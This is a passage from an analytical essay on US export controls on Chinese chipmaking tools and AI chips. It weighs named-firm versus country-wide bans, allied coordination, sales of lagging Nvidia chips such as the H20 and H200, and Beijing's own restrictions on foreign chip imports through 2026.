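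Supporters of broad controls can also point to industries that had no export controls. The United States did not restrict equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla's factory in Shanghai gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and the suppliers that grew up around it now serve Tesla's Chinese competitors. Allen does not claim that export controls would have prevented this, but these cases weaken the argument that continuing to sell China a product will keep it dependent on that product. China may take over the market for simple chipmaking tools whatever the United States does, in which case a broad ban would only make this happen sooner. The important question is how many years sooner, and nobody has a good estimate.

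### Named firms or the whole country?

The Entity List restricts firms by name, and a firm can easily change its name. Officials told CSIS that a Chinese or Russian buyer can set up a shell company in days, while finding out what that company is doing may take years. Lind and Mastanduno recount that some listed firms have dissolved and reopened as new companies, and that in one case Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft were soon dealing with the successor. China's National University of Defense Technology, which built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, obtained Intel's Xeon processors despite the American ban.

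State ownership in Chinese industry makes the problem worse. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that state-owned companies provided most of the five largest toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and that these companies' share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue had more than doubled since 2022. If the state owns both a restricted factory and an unrestricted one, a rule that names only the first depends on the second not sharing its machines and engineers.

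BIS tried a middle course in 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, but had suspended it by early 2026, after China retaliated. An ownership test would also miss a shell company registered in a relative's name. This is why McGuire (2025), testifying to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked for country-wide restrictions on every tool capable of advanced production.

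Closing these loopholes enlarges the market for Chinese suppliers, who miss out on orders when Huawei buys American equipment through a shell company. But the extra orders come from a customer the United States had already decided to cut off, so they are an unwanted side effect of enforcing the existing policy. A country-wide rule also cuts off customers that nobody had a reason to refuse.

How many extra customers a country-wide ban gives Chinese makers depends on who uses the product. A country-wide ban on EUV machines gives a Chinese maker hardly any more customers than a ban on a few named factories would, while one on simple etching machines gives it nearly every chip factory in China as a customer. Country-wide bans therefore help Chinese makers least when the product has few uses, but a list of named factories is also easiest to draw up for those products. Enforcement is a better reason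 to prefer a country-wide rule for them than the small benefit to Chinese makers.

### With or without the allies

When the United States acts alone, other countries' companies can take over the sales that American companies lose. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers can keep service staff in Chinese factories that American staff had to leave. As of late 2024, South Korea, Israel and Germany had not adopted comparable controls, according to Reinsch and colleagues. Japan's exports of chipmaking tools and related equipment to China reached $3.32 billion in the first quarter of 2024, up 82% from a year earlier. China was buying more from nearly all its suppliers at the time, so only part of the increase could have replaced American sales.

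This leaves American toolmakers with less money for research. Applied Materials expected new American restrictions to cost it $600 million in its 2026 financial year, TrendForce reports. Chinese toolmakers, however, may gain less from a unilateral ban than from an allied one. The earlier example can show why if the product is now a tool and American and allied firms each supply half of the imports. As before, the whole Chinese market yields $2 billion a year in profit, and imports start with 90% of it.

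| Who stops selling | What the remaining allied sellers do | Market open to the Chinese firm | Chance of success | Expected profit per year | Worth $0.5 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only | Take two-thirds of the American sales | 25% | 50% | $0.25 billion | No |
| Americans only | Take none | 55% | 50% | $0.55 billion | Yes, just |
| Americans and allies | None remain | 100% | 50% | $1 billion | Yes |
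| Americans and allies, who also withhold parts and know-how | None remain | 100% | 20% | $0.4 billion | No |

With these numbers, a unilateral ban can leave China's toolmakers no better or worse off, while an allied ban that still lets parts and know-how through helps them the most.

Chinese buyers prefer Chinese tools to allied ones, which the example doesn't take into account. An investor in YMTC told the *Financial Times* that the company uses Chinese equipment if it is usable, and looks to countries other than the United States only if it isn't. If most factories follow that rule, allied sellers will keep Chinese toolmakers out of the market only where the Chinese machine doesn't yet work well enough, which is still true of many of the most important machines.

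### What CoCom can teach

CoCom was the most ambitious attempt to make allies control the same goods. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of controlled goods, although CoCom was never a treaty. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics.

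Members could ask for exceptions, and in the 1970s they asked for thousands a year. Sales by one member also encouraged others to sell. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine had refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The machines helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. In the early 1980s the US government tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but the companies' own governments told them to ignore it.

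Conditions for allied export controls are less favorable now than during the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10% of the CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan and South Korea. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that only a short control list will keep the allies together, and they advise against a formal successor to CoCom.

However, CoCom is a poor guide to whether controls build up the target's industry. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas and gained little by inventing products that the country could no longer import. They had no larger profit to pursue, so the market-size effect hardly operated. Chinese toolmakers, by contrast, have shareholders and growing sales. Lind and Mastanduno recognize this difference and suggest that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. Their main examples, Huawei's 2023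 phone and DeepSeek's AI model, show that China advanced under the controls, but not that it advanced faster because of them.

The United States can also try to bind foreign companies without their governments' agreement. Its foreign direct product rules cover goods made abroad with certain American technology, and its de minimis rules cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 10% or 25%. Both give foreign companies a reason to remove American technology from their products. An industry source told CSIS of a Japanese toolmaker that was taking American components out of its machines and advertising the machines as free of American jurisdiction. American satellite makers' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005, which Lind and Mastanduno attribute to this kind of restriction.

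American toolmakers have also moved production abroad, because the early controls applied mainly to goods shipped from the United States. According to Allen, their sales to China were about 1.1 times US exports of chipmaking tools to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. Most of the machines they sell there now come from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

Controlling more products can therefore make it harder to get more countries to join. Talks on a fuller agreement with Japan and the Netherlands reportedly broke down because Washington wanted it to include tools for memory and older logic chips. Reinsch and colleagues suggest giving up some of those restrictions in exchange for closer agreement on the rest. This looks like a good trade, because the United States would stop protecting Chinese toolmakers from competition in the products they are most ready to make, and the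 allies would help deny China the tools it can't make yet.

### Which kinds of breadth enlarge the Chinese market?

A wider control increases the market-size effect when it stops foreign firms from making sales that Chinese firms could win within a few years, but it adds little when it covers products that Chinese firms can't make or inputs that have few buyers.

| What the wider control adds | Market open to Chinese firms | Their chance of success |
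|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products that they can nearly make | Much larger | Little change |
| Weaker versions of a controlled chip | Larger | Little change |
| Every buyer in the country, for a widely used tool | Much larger | Somewhat lower |
| Every buyer in the country, for a tool only advanced factories use | Slightly larger | Somewhat lower |
| Shell companies and affiliates of listed firms | Slightly larger | Lower |
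| Specialized parts, servicing and know-how | Slightly larger | Much lower |
| Allied sellers | Larger, by the sales they would have made | Lower, if they also withhold parts and staff |

The entries are judgments, and those on allied sellers depend most on the product. Chinese firms gain almost nothing when allies join controls on EUV machines, but allied controls on simple deposition tools would remove the Japanese and Korean competitors that still keep Naura from most of its home market.

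## Does selling lagging chips keep a rival dependent?

In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China, three months after halting them. The H20 is a lagging chip, one that a government lets firms export because it is weaker than the seller's best. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it Nvidia's fourth-best chip and told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued that such sales would deprive Huawei of a huge home market it could use to grow and then compete abroad.

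Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had lobbied for this policy. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies, has also argued that export controls helped Huawei and hurt American firms. Nvidia wants the revenue, and the US government takes a share of it, so neither is a neutral judge. But the argument follows directly from the market-size effect and should be judged on its merits.

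### Revenue, feedback and software

The simplest part of the argument is that foreign chip sales take revenue Chinese firms need to fund research. In the earlier worked example, a Chinese firm gave up on a new chip when foreign firms could still supply 60% of the market with weaker chips, because sales to the remaining customers would not cover the cost of the research.

Sales also give a chipmaker feedback. Many faults in AI chips appear only when a customer runs thousands of the chips together for weeks. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had tried to train its latest model on Huawei chips, at Beijing's urging, and failed because of persistent technical problems. Huawei's engineers presumably learned a lot from that failure. If DeepSeek could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted, it would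 have had little reason to help Huawei find the faults in its chips.

The dependence Lutnick had in mind comes from software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made code that Nvidia has developed since 2006. CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to use Huawei's equivalent, CANN, so it must rewrite some of its code, tune it again for speed and retrain its engineers. Most AI researchers work in a more general system such as PyTorch, which hides much of the difference between chips, but the code that makes a large model run fast often depends on the particular chip.

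Each CUDA user also makes CUDA more useful to the others by writing code they can borrow and by reporting bugs. The same would be true of CANN if enough people used it. Supporters of chip sales therefore worry more about losing developers than about losing revenue, because engineers who had learned to work without Nvidia would be harder to win back than a lost order.

### Chips built to fit under a limit

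BIS mainly measures an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The October 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise almost the same as its banned chips. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and began to measure performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon, so that sellers could not avoid the rule by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones. The densest chips now need a license if their TPP is at least 1,600.

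Nvidia responded to the 2023 limits with the H20, which has about 85% less processing power than the H100 but faster memory, because the limits did not cover memory. Training a model depends mostly on processing power, while running one usually depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. IFP points out that the H20 is therefore much worse than the H100 for training but better for running models. Running models has since become a much larger part of the demand for AI chips, so BIS limited what is now the less important part of the chip's performance.

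| Chip | TPP | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | License required, which Washington agreed in 2025 to grant |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | Chinese chip |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | about 15,800 | Licenses considered case by case |
| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | about 30,000 | Refused |
| Nvidia B300 | about 60,000 | Refused |

Chips made to fit under an export limit weaken the control. They are also a poor way to keep Chinese buyers dependent, because BIS has tended to ban them within a year or two, leaving the buyers to look for something else.

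### The terms for the H20 and H200

BIS stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 without changing its published limits. It sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for a particular product. The administration relented in July and promised to grant the licenses. President Trump said in August that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

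The H200 is a much better product. It uses the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, and it has roughly six times the H20's processing power. Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, and BIS set out the terms in a final rule on January 15, 2026, the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would deny such licenses. It now considers each application on its merits, if the sale meets these conditions:

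- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000, according to JD Supra, which covers AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- The seller must certify that American customers have enough supply and that production for China will not divert factory capacity from them.
- The Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, which include screening its own customers.
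- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the product's performance and security, as BIS explained when it announced the rule.
- The chip must leave from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse exports from other countries, as Covington (2026) points out.

Under the last condition, the government collects its quarter of the chips' value through an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to import them into the United States, where they incur the 25% tariff, before shipping them to China.

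The requirement that a chip already be on sale in the United States prevents Nvidia from selling China new chips designed to fall just under the export limits, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20. A new chip designed for China with a TPP of 20,900 would not qualify. The requirement also means that the best chip China can buy under the rule will get older every year.

By May 2026, BIS had approved sales of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that AMD could sell another 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent.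 The US military lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies.

If all 879,000 licensed chips were H200s, they would have as much processing power as about 1.16 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026, many of them with slower memory than the 910C. Filling these licenses would therefore have given Chinese companies nearly as much new computing power as Huawei is expected to supply that year. But BIS had marked the licenses "Approved, not shipped," and few of the chips arrived, mostly because Beijing held them up.

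### The position in December 2026

Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced the halt on November 17 without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The January rule remains in force, so the company could presumably resume shipments.

The US government has not approved the sale to China of any chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H200's. In August 2025 Trump considered allowing a Blackwell chip cut down by "30% to 50%", but he decided against it that autumn. In November 2026 he told Fox News that he would allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once Nvidia had something better, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). Asked again on November 29, he said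 that China should not have the chips. Congress was meanwhile rushing through a bill to ban the sale of any Nvidia chip to China for 18 months, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026).

Chinese companies have been using Blackwells anyway. Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) reports that by June 2026, American officials feared Chinese firms had bought the chips through overseas subsidiaries. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained on Blackwell systems, possibly in data centers outside China.

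### Where should the limit be?

A government that wants to sell lagging chips has to decide what they should lag behind. BIS set fixed numerical limits in 2022 and 2023. Lutnick's "fourth-best" chip, Trump's scaled-down Blackwell and the plan to release Blackwells in two or three years all set the limit relative to the best American chip. In a letter to Lutnick on August 25, 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee, proposed tying the limit to China's best chip instead.

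Moolenaar called his proposal a rolling technical threshold. American firms could sell chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China could make at a "commercially relevant scale." BIS would set the limit using TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips. American intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year, and the limit would rise as those chips improved.

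Suppose the best American chip scores 100 and improves by 50% a year, while the best Chinese chip scores 20 and improves by 30% a year. The table shows how far apart three limits would end up: a fixed score of 15, half the American best, and 10% above the Chinese best.

| | Now | In 2 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best American chip | 100 | 225 | 506 |
| Best Chinese chip | 20 | 34 | 57 |
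| Fixed limit | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Half the American best | 50 | 113 | 253 |
| 10% above the Chinese best | 22 | 37 | 63 |

A fixed limit gradually turns into a ban. The H20 already has only a fifth of the 910C's processing power, and although it is still useful for running models, it will eventually lose that market too. A limit set at half the power of the best American chip keeps customers away from Huawei but supplies far more computing power than that requires, because the legal chip's power rises from 2.5 times to more than four times that of the Chinese chip.

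Halving each chip's performance also does little to limit total computing power, because a data center can connect twice as many chips. The B30A would have had half the performance of Nvidia's B300 at about half the price. The Institute for Progress calculated that matching a group of B300s with B30As would cost only about 20% more, which Beijing could easily subsidize. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) puts the extra cost of training with H200s at about 50%.

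Moolenaar's rolling threshold is the best designed of these methods for discouraging Chinese research. Under a fixed limit, Huawei would have the market to itself once it made a better chip than the best one Nvidia could legally sell. The rolling threshold would let Nvidia sell a better chip after BIS's next annual assessment, so Huawei would earn perhaps a year of extra profit from its success.

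The threshold would be hard to set, though. Every Huawei AI chip that outside experts were known to have taken apart by late 2025 contained processor pieces from TSMC and memory from South Korea. If officials had counted only chips made entirely in China, the limit would have been well below the 910C. If they had counted the 910C, the H200 would still have exceeded it by about 32% in processing power and 50% in memory bandwidth, which is more than a marginal improvement. If American officials underestimated Huawei's chips, Huawei would benefit, and if they overestimated them, Chinese AI companies would.

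### The 10% cap

Moolenaar recognized that China could buy enormous numbers of weak chips, which he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips." He therefore proposed a second limit, which would cap China's total computing power, from chips it makes or buys, at 10% of America's.

The cap protects the American lead but undermines the aim of keeping China dependent. His letter gives figures of about 14 million AI chips for American companies in 2025 and up to 200,000 for Huawei. If all chips were equally powerful, the cap would allow China 1.4 million in total, of which American firms could supply 1.2 million, or 86%. If Huawei raised its output to 1 million, American firms could supply only 400,000. Each additional Huawei chip would displace an American one, so Huawei could expand without fear of competition. The rolling threshold makes success less profitable for a Chinese chipmaker,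 but the cap restores much of that profit.

Moolenaar might answer that China is too far behind for this to matter, which was fair in 2025. But the cap could also prevent sales altogether. IFP estimated in October 2025 that China had about 20% as much AI supercomputing capacity as the United States, which was already twice the cap. Sales would be possible only if the cap applied to the chips each country acquired in a year, rather than to all installed chips, and Moolenaar's letter is unclear on this. It also leaves out smuggled chips, which are a large part of China's computing power by Epoch AI's estimate.

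Moolenaar wanted to apply the same threshold to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. Renting suits a government that wants to keep a rival dependent, because the customer stays on CUDA, never owns the chip and can lose access within hours. The BIS (2026) rule on remote access, issued in November, also treats rented chips like exported ones, but with much stricter limits than he proposed. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-center revenue next year, according to Technopolis News, although Kress said that other buyers would make up for it. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest quarter were $2.4 billion. If Jefferies is roughly right, far more Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips was being met abroad than through the H200 licenses.

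### Can Huawei lose sales that it could not have made?

IFP's main objection to selling lagging chips is that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so American chips sold in China add to the country's computing power without taking customers from Huawei.

IFP's October report gives several reasons to think that Huawei's output is very small:

- The United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processors in 2025, after adjusting for quality.
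- Only 5% to 20% of the Ascend processors made in China worked, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. Taking this into account, the American advantage was about 170 to 180 times.
- China would make about one-seventieth as much high-bandwidth memory as the United States and its partners in 2026.

IFP published two sets of estimates of the American lead in AI computing power acquired in 2026, one in an October report on sales of the B30A and the other in a December report on sales of the H200. The December figures are ranges because Blackwell chips can do some calculations with 4-bit numbers, which makes them up to three times as fast, and nobody yet knew how much AI companies would use 4-bit calculations.

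| Policy | US advantage, B30A report | US advantage, H200 report |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 times | 21 to 49 times |
| Unlimited exports, lowest Chinese demand considered | 4 times | 4 to 6.7 times |
| Unlimited exports, highest Chinese demand considered | 0.9 times | 1.3 to 2.1 times |

These estimates show what China could gain under a permissive policy, but they predicted its purchases poorly. Even the lowest-demand scenario in the October report has China providing 22% to 26% of Nvidia's revenue. But the $2.4 billion of licensed sales is less than 5% of Nvidia's average quarterly revenue the year before. IFP had expected Beijing's restrictions on American chips to be short-lived because Chinese companies badly needed the chips.

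The forecasts of Huawei's output that IFP cited in October 2025 have held up better. They put the computing power of the chips Huawei would make in 2026 at between 62,000 and 160,000 B300s. SemiAnalysis, which forecast a decline, gave the low figure, and Bloomberg gave the high one. Epoch AI has more recently estimated that Huawei's 1.5 million chips will have less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships in 2026. If Nvidia ships as much as IFP expected, 4% would be about 174,000 B300s. Huawei's output therefore seems to be near the top of the range or slightly above it, and the prediction of a decline was wrong.

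Sales figures for the first half of 2026 also support the view that Huawei is limited by supply rather than demand. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled, even though Nvidia still shipped more chips to China than Huawei did. If Nvidia had taken many of Huawei's customers, Huawei would have had trouble growing so quickly.

### A worked example

Suppose Chinese companies want 1,000 AI chips a year, can import 600, and buy Chinese chips only to make up the difference. Chinese chipmakers can then sell at most 400 a year. This limit hurts them only if they can make more than that.

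| Chinese capacity | Chinese sales without imports | Chinese sales with 600 imports | Extra chips China gets from the imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 500 | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |

If Chinese firms can make 200 chips, they sell all 200 whether or not their customers can import, and imports quadruple the country's supply. If they can make 500, they sell 400 and lose 100 sales to imports. If they can make 1,000, they lose 600 sales to imports, and China gets no additional chips.

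Selling lagging chips is therefore a bad deal for the United States while Chinese capacity is low, but it gets better as capacity grows. Chinese capacity was clearly low in 2025 and probably still is. The Institute for Progress cites a forecast that SMIC's production of Ascend processors would grow about 2.75 times between the first and last quarters of 2026 as evidence that American sales would not discourage Chinese chipmakers. But if output keeps growing at close to that rate, imports will eventually start to displace Chinese chips, unless demand grows just as fast.

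### What the supply argument leaves out

Chipmakers build a factory for the market they expect when it opens. Suppose the Chinese industry can make 200 chips a year and is considering a factory that would make 300 more, starting in three years. It can expect to sell all 300 if nobody can import chips, but only 200 of them if imports remain at 600, so the factory would bring in a third less revenue. The imports take no sales from the industry today, but they could still deter it from building the factory. The drug companies that Acemoglu and Linn studied looked 10 to 20 years ahead, so chipmakers probably can look ahead three.

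This effect depends on how much demand grows. If Chinese companies wanted 1,500 chips by the time the factory opened, they could buy all 500 Chinese chips and 600 imported ones. The effect also depends on whether the industry expects imports to continue, and a license that Washington can withdraw at any time is weak evidence that they will.

Imports also lower prices. When companies want 1,000 chips and only 200 are available, they bid against each other and pay far more than a chip costs to make. If a chip costs $12,000 to make, it might sell for $25,000 during the shortage but only $18,000 once imports arrive. The profit of a firm that sells 200 chips in either case would then fall from $2.6 million to $1.2 million, leaving it less than half as much to spend on research.

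Something similar could happen with real chips. The Institute for Progress calculates that, per dollar, the H200 offers about 16% more processing power and 32% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. If Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they liked, Huawei would have to cut the 910C's price by about 14% to match the H200 on processing power per dollar, or by 24% to match it on memory bandwidth. It would probably have to cut further to make up for its less reliable software. Huawei can rely on state support, so lower profits may not reduce its research by much, but the claim that imports would have no effect on Huawei is too strong.

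The supply argument also mostly leaves out software. In the example with a capacity of 200, three-quarters of the chips Chinese companies buy are American if imports are legal, and none are under a ban. Huawei sells the same 200 chips either way, but to different customers. With imports available, the best AI companies would probably use Nvidia's chips for their hardest work and leave Huawei's to government offices and companies with simpler needs. Under a ban, some of the best engineers in China have to make Huawei's chips work, and Huawei's CANN software improves much faster.

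So far, however, a shortage of Huawei chips has also kept Chinese companies on CUDA. Huawei makes too few for all of them to abandon Nvidia, and signs of Blackwell training in Chinese models suggest that the leading companies haven't. They have stayed on CUDA through four years of bans by using older Nvidia chips, smuggled ones and data centers abroad. Lutnick's policy would have given Chinese companies more computing power in exchange for a dependence that largely existed already.

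Waiting to sell chips is also risky. By the time Chinese factories make enough chips for imports to displace, many developers may have moved to CANN, and a lagging Nvidia chip may no longer be enough to bring them back. The November rule on remote access speeds that move, because it makes it harder for Chinese companies to use CUDA abroad and gives them no legal way to use the newest chips at home. A government that wanted to keep Chinese developers on CUDA while giving them as little computing power as possible would probably license a modest amount of rented access and hold off selling chips until Huawei could supply the whole market by itself.

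## Can China's government protect the home market itself?

In early November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong. The US government had licensed sales of the H200, and Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but the Chinese government was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

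The worked examples so far assume that the exporting government alone decides how much of the market Chinese chipmakers get, but China's government can also block foreign chips. If Beijing would block them whatever Washington's rules were, a US export ban would bring Chinese chipmakers few extra customers, and allowing sales of lagging chips to China would take few away.

### How Beijing steers buyers

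Subsidies are Beijing's oldest method. They make research and factories cheaper, but they leave Chinese companies free to buy foreign chips, as most did for years. Purchase rules limit that choice. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* reports that by the summer of 2025 the government required data centers to buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese manufacturers.

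Chip factories have their own 50% rule, which covers tools. Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that officials were generally refusing to approve new capacity unless at least half of the equipment was Chinese. They relaxed the requirement for advanced production lines that Chinese toolmakers could not yet equip. Beijing had not published the rule, and Reuters relied on unnamed sources.

Beijing can also stop a chip at the border. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that every H200 purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs boundary, so a company can take delivery there without bringing the chips into the market Beijing is protecting.

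Security reviews are harder for foreigners to contest, because officials don't have to mention Chinese competitors. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, reviewed the American memory maker Micron and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip. Chinese suppliers stood to gain in both cases, though officials may well have had real security concerns.

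A subsidy costs the government money but never leaves a company short of chips, whereas a strict purchase quota can leave a data center half empty if Chinese factories don't make enough. Case-by-case approval is the most flexible of these methods, because officials can let in more foreign chips when Huawei falls behind and fewer when it catches up.

### What came before the controls

For decades Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy more Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. In 2014 and 2015 it began a much larger program, which aimed for Chinese producers to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025. CSIS cites an estimate that China has spent $150 billion of public money so far, nearly three times what the United States authorized in its CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

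| Measure | Date | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| National chip program and 70% target | 2014–2015 | Producers |
| Roadmap for Chinese DUV and EUV machines | 2015 | Producers |
| Document 79, on removing Western technology | September 2022 | Buyers |
| Restriction on Micron's products | May 2023 | Buyers |
| Order to remove foreign chips from telecom networks | 2024 | Buyers |
| Half of data centers' AI chips to be Chinese | By mid-2025 | Buyers |
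| Half of new factories' tools to be Chinese | By December 2025 | Buyers |
| Case-by-case approval of H200 purchases | 2026 | Buyers |

Beijing's funding and targets therefore came before the controls, and most of its known orders to buyers came afterward. Document 79 is a borderline case because it was issued just before the October 2022 rules but after Washington had cut off ZTE and Huawei.

The early program expanded the industry but did not win over its customers. Chinese-made chips met only about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, less than half the target. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, according to CSIS, and demand for their machines stayed low through 2021. Their share then rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. In etching and thin-film deposition, it reached 40%.

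CSIS concludes that the controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. Most of the evidence is that the timing fits, and CSIS acknowledges that nobody has comprehensive data on how fast Chinese buyers are switching. It also says that a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022 followed the controls, although the main ones took effect only that October. The toolmakers' gains have other possible causes. Ten years of subsidies should eventually produce better machines, and Chinese factories were adding a great deal of capacity for older chips, which simpler tools can make. Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometer production, which is far from the most advanced.

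Even so, Beijing had not closed the AI chip market to foreign companies before the controls. Nvidia had about 95% of it, if Jensen Huang's figure is roughly right. A government already determined to reserve the market for Chinese firms would probably not have left so much of it to an American company, unless it thought those firms had nothing good enough to sell.

### Refusing the H20

Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025, and Howard Lutnick made his remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" on July 15. Some senior Chinese leaders found it insulting, partly because it recalled the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to legalize opium. Beijing directed the Cyberspace Administration, the planning agency and the industry ministry to find ways to discourage H20 purchases. Chinese companies cut or postponed their orders just after Nvidia had asked TSMC for more H20s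 to meet what looked like very high demand.

Lutnick's remark probably sped up this campaign but didn't start it. China already required data centers to buy half their AI chips domestically, and state media were calling the H20 unsafe and outdated. Beijing also lost less by refusing the H20 than it would have by refusing a better chip. The H20 had far less processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so China mainly gave up the H20's fast memory. A lagging chip can therefore be too weak to keep a rival dependent, because the rival's government can refuse it without losing much.

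### The H200 standoff

The H200 was harder for Beijing to refuse because it was better than anything Huawei sold. After President Trump agreed to the sales in December 2025, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned to cap the number of advanced AI chips they could import. BIS had licensed about ten Chinese companies by May 2026, but China's planning agency never let the orders go through.

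By early July Beijing was planning a limited exception. *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) reports that selected companies, including Alibaba, would be able to buy small numbers of H200s. Buyers would have to explain why they needed the Nvidia chip rather than a Chinese one. ByteDance and the AI company DeepSeek had also been expecting approvals. According to Quaggin, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on July 14 that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial." His count covered both the mainland and Hong Kong, so most of the H200s stored in Hong Kong in November had presumably arrived after he spoke.

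The first sizable deliveries became public in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American allowance was up to 100,000 chips according to the report, but 75,000 Nvidia chips according to the license records that Congress released. Beijing had therefore let in only 10 to 13% of what Washington allowed.

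The government wanted the companies to keep the rest of the processors outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers. Regulators told the companies they could ship the processors to Hong Kong, but the city does not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware.

Nvidia ended this arrangement, at least for now, when it halted shipments in November. If an H200 cost about $25,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the previous quarter would amount to 96,000 chips, or roughly 10,000 for each of the ten licensed companies. This fits reports from August and November that each was getting about 10,000.

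Beijing's restrictions may not fully explain the halt. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes Nvidia's management as clearly more cautious about China since Huang's departure. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls, to which its compliance teams will report directly (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). The company may have decided that small, politically awkward sales were no longer worth the trouble.

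Nvidia could easily afford to stop its licensed sales to China, which made up about 2% of its data-center revenue for the quarter. That revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier.

### How much of the market is Chinese?

Estimates of the Chinese share are rough. According to IDC, Huawei had 28% of shipments in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia had 34%. If nearly all the suppliers of the remaining 38% were Chinese, domestic firms had about two-thirds of the market. TrendForce had projected a domestic share of 50% for 2026, according to CSIS. The Chinese share could be smaller if measured by computing power.

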